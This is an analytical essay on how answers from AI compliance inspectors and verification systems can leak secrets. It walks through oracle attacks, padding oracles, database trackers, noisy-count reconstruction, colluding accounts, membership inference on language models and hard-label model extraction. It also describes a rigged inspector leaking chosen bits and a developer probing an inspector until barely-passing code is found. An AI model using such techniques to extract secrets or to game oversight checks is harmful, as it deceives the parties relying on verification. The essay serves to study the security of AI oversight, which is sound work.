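A recent disclosure shows roughly how much outsiders can work out from a few real numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published part of the company's record of *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

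A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

The record covers 13 models. If we round each loss to two decimals and assume it lies between 0.60 and 1.00, it has 41 possible values, so specifying it takes about 5.4 bits. All 13 losses take about 70 bits, fewer than the 80 bits in our session. Readers also needed the models' dates, which were already public for released models.

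In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A competitor could learn from this that OpenAI's pretraining progress had sped up sharply, and roughly when.

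The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although almost three years separate the two models. Don't Worry About the Vase's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from this that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. A rival deciding in 2025 whether to put its money into pretraining or into those later stages would have wanted to know this.

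On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combined the record with public remarks. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the field widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guessed that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so gw suggested that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research, and then done a few progressively larger, possibly overlapping runs. gw offers this as the default explanation to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

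Such guesses can go wrong, so a rival that bet its research budget on the curve would be taking a risk. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits there was little of it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

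Outsiders have also tried to identify models that were deliberately anonymized. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models on a capability index, with some identified only by labels such as "Model 2", and Anthropic let it share almost none of the underlying data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the anonymous models had the same dates as public ones and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also guessed that "Model 4" belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family, partly because of its timing and partly because of its high score.

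The loss record does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability scores rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best of these models overall. If that holds for OpenAI, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a rival that saw only the losses would miss about half of the progress. Raschka would have liked the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, a rival cannot easily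 tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. These disclosures don't show that leaking facts of this size is harmless, because companies choose what they publish and will hold back whatever would hurt them most.

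Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on loss and stay within each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. An AI inspector could check such a limit and report only whether a developer's models had stayed within it, without publishing a curve. B would still learn from each "compliant" verdict that none of A's models had gone beyond the limit, but A would have agreed to disclose that.

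### Why a hint may be worth less

The $40 million in our example is probably too high. One reason is that B may be unable to use what it learns. Raschka notes that pretraining gains can come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. If gw is right, OpenAI's jump in 2026 came from two years of such work arriving together, and B could not reproduce that just from hearing that "pretraining works again". If B has only an even chance of making the right direction succeed, its expected earnings halve to $50 million with the bit and $30 million without it, so the bit is worth $20 million.

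B might also have learned A's result without the leak, since researchers change employers, labs publish papers and executives talk to journalists. gw thinks that public information largely explains the jump in METR's chart. If there is an even chance that B would have learned the result in time this way, the value of the bit halves again, to $10 million, which is still a lot for one answer. Public information also helps an attacker, because it leaves fewer possibilities for the leaked bits to narrow down. gw could date OpenAI's training runs from a handful of losses only because so much else was already known.

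Finally, facts about AI development go out of date quickly. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's newest model would fall by 0.01 in a little over three weeks, compared with five and a half months at the earlier pace. A rival that learned the current figure would soon have an old one. This protects secrets when inspections are rare, but under the agreement between A and B, each week's verdict could update any leaked fact. Some facts also last longer than others, since a training run will be over in a few months but an approach that works at scale may keep working for years.

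I expect these discounts to matter most between companies that hire from the same pool of staff and read the same papers. Rival states may share much less, and a state may value a hint about its rival's military AI at far more than any sum in our example.

### When the attacker chooses the bits

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It describes a verification system for rival states. The inspected state keeps full records of what its AI hardware did. When the other state challenges a random sample of these records, the inspected state feeds the sample into an isolated group of computers at its own site. These computers check the records and release a short result in an agreed format.

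Some of these computers belong to the asking state and handle model weights, customer data and training data, so Cankaya warns that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" there. The rest of the data centre can tolerate more leakage. At the ordinary AI servers, the main worry is that the inspected state might use hidden channels to run secret AI work, which a low enough limit on hidden traffic makes impractical.

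A few bits could hardly endanger the weights, which are far too long to leak that way, but they can give away short secrets. This danger is greater with a rigged computer than with an honest inspector, because a rigged computer can choose which bits to send. An honest verdict is about the agreed rule, and B learns something else from it only by luck or careful questioning. A rigged computer can read everything in the sample, work out the answer to the question its owner cares about most, and send only that answer. With eight bits, it can send one of 256 messages its owner prepared in advance, such as "their large run has failed" or "they have given up on direction Y".

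Cankaya would guard against this by having at least three computers, each from a different supply chain, do the same work and compare their outputs before any output is released. A rigged computer can still leak one bit to the asking state by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the mismatch blocks the release and the asking state learns from the block. So Cankaya wants the two states to agree beforehand on how many such faults they will tolerate before suspecting each other.

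## How repeated yes-or-no answers rebuild a secret

A rigged inspector can leak whichever bit its owner values most, and a party that chooses its questions well can get much the same result from an honest inspector. Computer scientists call a system an *oracle* when an attacker uses its answers, one after another, to work out something the system's owner did not mean to reveal.

The basic method is binary search, the repeated halving that B used earlier to find A's configuration, and it finds a secret of *L* bits in *L* true-or-false questions. A would object if B asked for its secrets directly, but B can ask questions that sound like compliance checks. Suppose A has an undisclosed way of rewarding its models, and B asks these questions under the agreement not to train on visible reasoning:

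| B's question | Why it sounds relevant to the rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model compute any part of the reward? | It might read the reasoning | Yes |
| Does that model see anything besides the final answer? | It might see the reasoning | Yes |
| Does it score individual steps? | The steps might be passages of reasoning | Yes |
| Are those steps actions, such as running a program? | If not, they are probably reasoning | Yes |
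| Is it a copy of the model in training? | A copy might favour its own way of reasoning | Yes |

A has kept the rule, because no reward depends on the reasoning text. But B now knows that A has each model grade its own actions, one at a time. B can distinguish up to 32 methods with five yes-or-no answers, and B chose each question based on the earlier answers.

B needs even fewer questions if it already has a good guess. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) proves that a questioner with any prior can find a number in at most *H* + 1 questions on average, where *H* is the prior's Shannon entropy. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A uses configuration 17 out of 1,024, it can ask about 17 first and will need about six questions on average instead of ten.

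The same result holds if the questioner may ask only "Is it less than *c*?" and "Is it equal to *c*?" So limiting the form of the questions gives little protection if the questioner can choose *c*. Many proposed AI rules set a threshold for the computation in a training run, so asking about one would sound natural. If B knows only that A's run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, seven such questions narrow the figure to a range whose ends differ by about 7%.

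### Servers that reject badly formed messages

Cryptographers have known for decades how much an attacker can learn from a one-bit reply. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to decrypt a message using a server that reveals only whether its input is well formed.

In RSA encryption, the server publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*. A sender turns the message into a number *m* and sends *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*, the remainder when *m*ᵉ is divided by *n*. Only the server has the private key that recovers *m*. Under the PKCS #1 standard, the message must begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random filler, a zero byte and the data. If *n* is *k* bytes long and *B* is 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾, a well-formed *m* lies between 2*B* and 3*B* − 1. Many servers returned an error if the format was wrong.

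An attacker who has intercepted *c* can multiply it by *s*ᵉ, for any number *s*, and the result decrypts to *m* × *s* mod *n*. The server's reply then shows whether this new number is well formed, which gives the attacker partial information about *m*.

In a toy version, let *n* be 1,000 and let the well-formed numbers be 20 to 29. The attacker knows that *m* is one of these ten and tries *s* = 38. The ten possible products are 760, 798, 836, 874, 912, 950, 988, 1,026, 1,064 and 1,102. Only 1,026 leaves a remainder between 20 and 29 when divided by 1,000, so if the server accepts the message, *m* must be 27.

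With real keys, the attack takes several rounds:

1. The attacker tries values of *s*, starting near *n*/3*B*, until the server accepts one. For some whole number *r*, the product *m* × *s* then lies between 2*B* + *rn* and 3*B* − 1 + *rn*. Dividing by *s* gives a short interval for each possible *r*, and *m* is in one of them.
2. The attacker finds another *s* that the server accepts and keeps only the parts of the intervals that fit both replies. This usually leaves a single interval.
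3. The attacker picks larger and larger values of *s*, so that each acceptance cuts the interval roughly in half, until one number remains.

Bleichenbacher estimated that this takes about 2²⁰ queries, or a million, for a 1,024-bit key. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. Almost all the queries go into the early searches because, by his cautious estimate, only about one random number in 364,000 is well formed. The halving at the end takes about 11,000 queries. For keys of certain lengths, where well-formed numbers are more common, the attack needs about 2¹³ queries, or 8,000.

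Bleichenbacher ran these tests against his own simulated server. A colleague checked three real servers for SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, and only one leaked no information. One of the others checked the message thoroughly but sent different error messages for different faults, which was enough for the attack.

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a much faster attack on another common form of encryption, in which both sides share a secret key. The sender cuts the message into blocks of, say, eight bytes and fills up the last block with padding: one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. To decrypt a block, the server applies the secret key to get an intermediate block, then combines this with the previous encrypted block using XOR. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit, and a second XOR with the same byte undoes the first.

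The attacker wants to read one captured block and proceeds as follows:

1. Put a made-up block in front of the captured one and send both. The server computes the intermediate block, combines it with the made-up block and checks the padding.
2. Change the last byte of the made-up block until the server accepts. The result then almost certainly ends in 1, so the attacker can work out the last intermediate byte by XORing its own byte with 1.
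3. Set that last byte so that the result will end in 2, and vary the byte before it until the server accepts again. This reveals the second-to-last intermediate byte.
4. Continue through all eight bytes, then combine the intermediate block with the real previous encrypted block to get the original text.

The padding check lets the attacker confirm one byte at a time, so each byte takes 128 attempts on average and an eight-byte block takes 1,024. Guessing all eight bytes at once could take up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, more than 18 billion billion.

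The attack works only if the server keeps answering. In TLS, the successor to SSL, a padding error ended the session. Vaudenay called such a server a "bomb oracle". An attacker with only one attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the last byte and a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the last two. In the version of the protocol for mobile phones, a padding error only triggered a warning, so the attacker could continue.

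### Totals that single out one person

Statistical databases posed a similar problem in the 1970s. A census office or employer might let researchers ask for counts and totals but not for anyone's individual record. To protect those records, it could refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979), which built on work by Jan Schlörer, showed that this safeguard almost never works.

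Their example is a table of 12 university employees. The software answers only if a question covers at least two people and at most ten. The upper limit is necessary because someone could otherwise ask about everyone except one person and subtract. The attacker knows that Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors and wants to know her salary. Two permitted questions are enough:

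- The five women earn $90,000 in total.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total.

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The second group is called a *tracker*. An attacker who used this method would need a new tracker for each person, but Denning and colleagues also found a general version that works for everyone. It uses any group *T* of moderate size, such as the men. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about directly:

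total for *C* = total for (*C* or *T*) + total for (*C* or not *T*) − total for everyone

Adding the first two totals counts the members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The attacker is not allowed to ask for the total for everyone, but can get it by adding the men's total to the women's. Almost every database contains a general tracker, and blocking general trackers would require limits so strict that the database would be of little use for statistics.

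B can use the same trick with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the inspector refuses questions about single training runs, and B wants to know whether run 12 used technique X. B asks whether any of runs 1 to 12 used it, and then whether any of runs 1 to 11 did. If the answers are "yes" and "no", run 12 used it. If both are "yes", B tries again, grouping run 12 with different runs.

### Why small errors don't protect the data

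Making the answers slightly wrong can fail to protect the secret, as *Even Data Bases That Lie Can Be Compromised* (DeMillo, Dobkin and Lipton, 1978) showed. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) established how large the errors must be.

Dinur and Nissim model a database as a list of *n* secret bits, which could record whether each of A's *n* training runs used technique X. The attacker may name any set of runs and ask how many of them used it. Every answer may be wrong by up to *E*. They proved that if *E* is much smaller than √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire list with a manageable number of questions and a reasonable amount of computation. With 10,000 runs, √*n* is 100, so errors of a few runs in counts of several thousand would give almost no protection.

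A four-run example can be worked by hand. The true list is 1101, where 1 means a run used X and 0 means it did not. B knows only that each answer may be off by one.

1. B asks about all four runs. The true count is 3, but the inspector answers 4. B concludes that the count is at least 3, which leaves 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.
2. B asks about runs 1 and 3. The true count is 1, but the inspector answers 0. B concludes that at most one of the two used X, which leaves 0111 and 1101.
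3. B asks about runs 2 and 3. The true count is again 1, and the inspector again answers 0. This rules out 0111 and leaves only 1101.

All three answers were wrong, yet B has the full list. B was lucky, because other errors would have left several lists possible. With many runs and errors well below √*n*, an attacker doesn't need such luck.

To see why, first suppose B can ask about every possible set of runs. B then looks for any list that fits all the answers to within *E*, and will find at least one because the true list fits. Now take the set of runs that used X but that B's list marks 0. B asked about exactly this set. The true count is the size of the set, the count from B's list is 0, and both are within *E* of the answer, so the set contains at most 2*E* runs. By the same argument, B's list wrongly marks at most 2*E* runs as 1, so it has at most 4*E* mistakes in total. With 10,000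 runs and answers that are off by up to 10, the list would get at most 40 runs wrong.

Asking about every set would take 2ⁿ questions, but random sets work almost as well. If a wrong list differs from the true one in a fixed share of the runs, the two lists' counts for a random set will typically differ by on the order of √*n*. If the error in the answers is much smaller than this, each question has a good chance of ruling out the wrong list. Since there are at most 2ⁿ lists, a number of questions roughly proportional to *n* is enough to rule out all the lists that differ this much. Checking the lists one by one would take too long, so Dinur and Nissim use linear programming, a fast, standard optimization method, and ask somewhat more questions.

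B can still get these counts from an inspector that answers only yes or no. B can ask "Did more than 500 of these runs use X?" and keep halving the range of possible counts. For 1,000 runs, this takes at most ten answers per count. A later section covers how to add enough noise to protect the data.

### What turns an inspector into an oracle

These attacks all need control over the questions and enough reasonably reliable answers. Control matters because, as with A's configurations, naming candidates one at a time reveals far less than halving the list. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a questioner who can test only one of *N* items at a time and has no other information. This questioner has to test all *N* to be certain that none of them is positive. Forty such questions have about a 4% chance of finding one technique among 1,024.

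Answers are more reliable on simple facts than on questions of judgment. When Rowstron tested his prototype on its own code, it correctly answered all six factual questions, such as whether any file imports a certain software library. He also audited his 21 codebases twice, the second time giving the questioner the wrong research paper. Three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was of production quality, but 18 of the 63 answers to them still changed. This favours an attacker, because secrets are often plain facts, while compliance can be a matter of judgment.

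B can also repeat a question. If the inspector is right 90% of the time, B has only a 35% chance of getting ten correct answers in a row. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, if the errors are independent. Repetition would not help if a model misread the same line of code every time.

*Bits Leaked per Query* gives the minimum number of answers an attack needs as log(1/ε) divided by the bits leaked per answer, where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. Early in Bleichenbacher's attack, the server rejects nearly everything, so an average reply leaks only about 0.00005 bits and the attacker needs a great many replies. That is practical against a fast server but less so against an AI inspector. At 45 seconds per answer, typical of the simple questions in Rowstron's test, a million queries would take about a year and a half, while ten questions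 that each halve the remaining possibilities would take less than eight minutes.

Defenders of such inspections could reply that honest compliance questions don't have this structure. They would be right about the weekly verdict between A and B, as long as nobody can change the question or what it covers and the verdict depends only on whether A kept the rule. After a year of "compliant" verdicts, B knows only that A complied for 52 weeks. The reply also holds fairly well for isolated checks that almost always come back negative, unless B already has a strong suspicion.

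It fails once the asking party can follow up, for instance to find out whether a breach was accidental. An honest investigator would narrow down the cause by asking which part of the code was responsible, which runs it affected and when it began, choosing each question based on the last answer. Someone searching for A's secrets would follow the same procedure. In Rowstron's audits, an AI questioner broke five broad questions about each codebase into 23 to 54 narrower ones this way. A conscientious investigator would also want to ask most of the questions in the table about A's rewards.

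Screening questions one at a time would therefore miss much of the danger. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), which tests whether AI agents keep secrets in conversation, gives a separate model the secret and the whole exchange. That model counts a leak if the agent states the secret or if the attacker infers it with high confidence from answers that never state it.

### Askers who pool their answers

A may face inspections on behalf of several rivals, each with its own allowance of questions. If those rivals share what they learn, A in effect faces one questioner with their combined allowance. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, proves this for services that let many accounts use a language model to search the same private documents. *k* accounts with *n* queries each can learn exactly what one account with *k* × *n* queries could, even if each chooses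 its queries based on the others' answers.

Rowstron's limit of 40 questions per session stops a single party from reading out a 256-bit key in one session. But seven parties could divide the key between them and ask for 40 bits or fewer each. One party could also read out the whole key over seven sessions if A never changed it.

Noise slows this down without stopping it. If each answer contains fresh random noise, colluding accounts can ask the same question and average the replies. Burnat measures the effect with ε, the standard differential privacy measure of how much one document can change the probabilities of the answers. For the type of noise he studies, the group's ε grows with the square root of the number of accounts. If a service promises each account an ε of 1, the combined ε is about 3.2 for ten colluding accounts and 7.1 for fifty.

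In one of his simulations, attackers tried to tell whether a collection contained a particular document. Using a single account's score, they ranked a collection with the document above one without it 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With 20 accounts, this rose to 64%. In a more realistic test on a million passages, attackers who saw only the ordinary search results did little better than chance.

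The service cannot detect accounts sharing their answers afterwards, and A could not detect its rivals doing so either. Burnat's audit estimates how many accounts are working together, but it may miss accounts that deliberately vary their behaviour.

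## What label-only attacks on machine-learning models show

An inspector that returns only "compliant" or "not compliant" hides how close the decision was. Similarly, an image classifier computes a score for every possible label, but many services show users only the label with the highest score. Researchers have tested whether outsiders can infer hidden information from these labels alone, mostly through two attacks.

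*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records, where learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has cancer. *Model extraction* means copying a model by studying its answers. Most early attacks of both kinds used the model's confidence scores, so hiding or blurring the scores looked like a defence.

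### Recovering a score from labels

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and score-based membership inference exploits this. Without scores, an attacker can still guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. On a test set where half the records come from the training data, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

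An attacker can guess that a record was in a model's training data if the model labels it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. If the model labels all its training records correctly but only 60% of new ones, this guess is right 70% of the time on an equal mix of the two. Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on this by querying the model with many altered copies of the same record.

A simple model shows why this works. A logistic classifier multiplies each feature of a record *x* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a score *h* between 0 and 1. It answers "yes" if the score is above one half. The records with a score of exactly one half form the *decision boundary*, and the distance from *x* to that boundary is

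distance = ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. Anyone who knows the distance and ‖*w*‖ can therefore calculate the score. If ‖*w*‖ is 1, a record with a score of 0.88 lies about 2 units from the boundary and a record with a score of 0.98 about 3.9 units. Now suppose the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to many copies of each record. The label will survive in about 84% of copies of the first record and 97% of copies of the second. By counting surviving labels, the attacker has measured the hidden score.

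Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the same relationship to hold roughly for neural networks, and tested three ways of measuring it: shifting or rotating images slightly, adding random noise, and using a search that starts from a wrongly labelled image and moves along the boundary towards the record in question. The attacker chooses the cut-off between "member" and "non-member" by testing on its own model, trained on similar data.

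The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, where a coin toss would score 50%. The label-only results come from the boundary search for the two image datasets and from random noise for the others.

| Dataset | Guess from correct labels | Score-based attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 83.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.2 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
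| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 67.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

The label-only attacks came within four percentage points of the score-based ones on every dataset and beat them on two. They also defeated MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's scores but never its top label. MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to 50% on MNIST and the four datasets of personal records, but the label-only results in the table did not change.

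The attacker makes up for the missing scores with extra queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, at a cost of about $0.25. The noise attack on the personal records used 10,000 queries. Even with fewer than 100 queries, the attacks on CIFAR-10 beat the simple guess by four points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that limiting queries would help, since an attacker can open several accounts.

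The conditions favoured the attacker because the target models had memorized much of their small training sets. The attacks grew weaker as the training sets grew.

### One well-prepared question

Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, cut the number of queries to one per record. Their attacker does the rest of the work beforehand, on its own computers:

1. Train several surrogate models on data similar to the target's training data.
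2. Take the record in question and alter it in small steps, using some of the surrogates to find the most damaging changes.
3. Stop as soon as the other surrogates lose confidence in the correct label. The alteration is now just large enough to fool a model that has never seen the record.
4. Send the altered record to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the record was probably in its training data.

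On CIFAR-10, 96% of the records this attack flagged were in the training data. The best earlier label-only attack in the comparison reached 71% with about 6,000 queries. The attack depends heavily on tailoring the alteration to each record. When Peng and colleagues gave every record an alteration of the same size, the attack found 20% of the training records but wrongly flagged 13% of the others.

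The attack reached its 96% by flagging only about 5% of the training records. These figures give its single query a min-entropy capacity of only about 0.07 bits. As with asking "Is it number 17?" about A's configuration, the average leakage is tiny, but the rare positive answer makes it almost certain that the person's record was in the training data.

The attacker needs plenty of data similar to the target's training data for its surrogates. Peng and colleagues used 25,000 images from the same collection, none of which were in the target's training data. They did not need to know the target's design.

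### Language models that return only text

A language model also has hidden scores, which are the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Most commercial services return only the text. To find out whether a passage was in the training data, an attacker has to estimate those probabilities from what the model writes.

Attacks adapted from those on image models did not work on language models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the opening of a passage by swapping words, replacing words, or translating it into another language and back. They then checked how closely the model's continuations matched the passage's real continuation. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, these attacks ranked a training passage above a new one 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. He, Li and colleagues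 suggest that a language model treats most of its training texts much like new text because it sees them only once or a few times. They also suggest that changing whole words is too crude to detect the small difference that remains.

Their own attack goes through the passage word by word. At each step, it gives the model the preceding text and compares the model's next word with the real one. A closer match in meaning suggests that the model gave the real word a higher probability. The attacker uses an older public model to learn how to convert closeness into probability. The attack ranked passages correctly 64% of the time, the same as an attack that could see the real probabilities.

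A more direct method is to ask for the same thing repeatedly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that samples several continuations of a passage and measures their overlap with the real ending. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), Niu, Ge and Huang sample only the next word, but at every position in the passage. They count how often the model produces the real word or one close to it in meaning. They then repeat the process with other passages placed in front, some known to be in the training data and some known not to be, and compare the results. With ten samples per position, their attack ranked passages correctly 91% of the time for GPT-5-Chat, 78% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 66% for Claude-4.5-Haiku, all models from 2025. Testing a 32-word passage takes roughly a thousand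 queries, with ten samples at each of the 32 positions for three versions of the passage.

Much of the attack's success comes from the passages placed in front. On Pythia-6.9B, the attack scored 55% to 62% without them and about 85% with them. If the attacker had mislabelled six of the fourteen passages, the score fell to chance.

The choice of benchmark may also make these attacks look more effective than they are. WikiMIA, the benchmark on which He and colleagues got 64%, separates training texts from new ones by date, so an attack can succeed partly by detecting that a text is recent. On a second benchmark, which avoids this problem, their attack scored about 54% on ordinary web pages but 83% to 87% on code from GitHub.

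In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether a model learned about a particular person in training, rather than whether it saw a particular passage. They give the model a name and a few clues, ask questions in five styles borrowed from police and intelligence interviewing, and measure how similar the answers are to one another. A small classifier then predicts whether the model learned about that person. Its best ranking score was 97%, though it did worse on organisations. The questions are fixed in advance, and any user could plausibly ask them.

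### Copying a model by tracing its boundary

Model extraction uses the decision boundary more directly. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Lowd and Meek introduced the first such attack in 2005. Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services in 2016.

A linear classifier is the easiest target. Suppose a program measures two properties of a file, *x* and *y*, and flags the file if 2*x* + 5*y* is more than 20. The attacker knows the rule's general form but not the numbers 2, 5 and 20.

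1. The attacker sets *y* to 0 and tries different values of *x*. Repeated halving shows that the label changes at *x* = 10.
2. The attacker sets *x* to 0 and finds in the same way that the label changes at *y* = 4.
3. The boundary is the straight line through these two points, *x*/10 + *y*/4 = 1, which is the same line as 2*x* + 5*y* = 20.

The attacker can now predict every label. Copying a linear classifier with more features takes one search per feature. If each search takes 20 queries, copying one for small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values takes about 61,000 queries. The attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the numbers from labels, because 4*x* + 10*y* > 40 flags exactly the same files as 2*x* + 5*y* > 20.

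Neural networks are harder because their boundaries bend. In the networks that these attacks target, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the neuron is on) or zero if it is not (the neuron is off). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear classifier and its boundary is flat. When a neuron switches, the boundary changes direction. An attacker can therefore follow the boundary, find the bends, and work out the direction of the flat piece on each side of a bend. Several bends caused by the same neuron reveal its weights, but not whether the neuron switches on or off when the attacker crosses the bend. Once the attacker has determined this for every neuron in the first layer, it can start on the second.

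Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed that the work of extracting a network's weights from its labels need not grow exponentially with the size of the network. The best earlier label-only attack had managed four neurons. Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of a network with 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters, but they read some information from inside the network, assumed that the earlier layers had already been copied perfectly, and left out a sorting step that would have taken weeks.

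Later work dealt with these gaps. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out that some neurons in deep networks almost never switch, so finding their bends could take exponentially many queries after all. They recover such neurons from their effect on the next layer. Chen and colleagues cut the sorting step for 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They also copied the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a faster way to tell on which side of a bend a neuron is switched on.

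*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Extraction took about 5.3 billion queries for each smaller network and 106 billion for each larger one, and the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs.

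The attack is still very inefficient. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, or some 430,000 bits at 32 bits each. Each answer is one of ten labels and carries at most 3.3 bits, so the theoretical minimum is about 130,000 queries, and the attack used some 40,000 times as many. Better attacks could close much of that gap. But the attacker must also know the network's architecture and be able to submit arbitrary high-precision numbers, which a language model that reads words does not accept. At 45 seconds per answer, an AI inspector would need more than 7,500 years to answer 5.3 billion questions. These attacks do not threaten to expose a large language model's weights through an inspector's verdicts.

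### From classifiers to inspectors

The attacks on scores are more relevant to inspections. B cannot add noise to A's code, but it can reword the same question many times and count how often it gets each answer.

Suppose A follows the rule against training on visible reasoning, then introduces a new model that grades actions. The new code also complies but looks more like a breach, so the inspector's chance of wrongly answering "not compliant" to a given wording of the question rises from 5% to 30%. If B words the question 20 ways, it can expect one wrong answer before the change and six after. Most answers are "compliant" in both cases, but if the errors are independent, B could tell the two situations apart about 94% of the time and so learn that A has changed its rewards.

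The 20 answers leak much less than the 20 bits the general limit allows. If the wordings are interchangeable, only the number of "not compliant" answers matters. That number can be anything from 0 to 20, which gives 21 possibilities, so the answers leak at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A hundred wordings would raise this maximum only to about 6.7 bits. Rewording is a poor way to extract a long secret, but a few bits are enough to reveal whether A has changed its grader.

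Nobody appears to have tried this on an AI inspector, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Rewording failed for He and colleagues, but they were looking for faint traces of training data, whereas an inspector is given the relevant files. Niu and colleagues succeeded by asking the same thing many times, and Zhu and Yang by asking in several styles. Rowstron's audits showed that an inspector's verdicts can depend on details that should not matter. But rewording and repetition don't help B if the inspector makes the same mistake every time.

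Inspections differ most from attacks on classifiers in who controls the data. In the image attacks, the attacker chooses every input. In an inspection, the files belong to A, and B can at most choose which of them a question covers. Only A can submit slightly altered files. If A can run the inspector as often as it likes, it can use the verdicts to cheat. It can start with one version of its code that passes and one that fails, then test versions in between to find the most aggressive one that still passes. This process reveals none of A's secrets.

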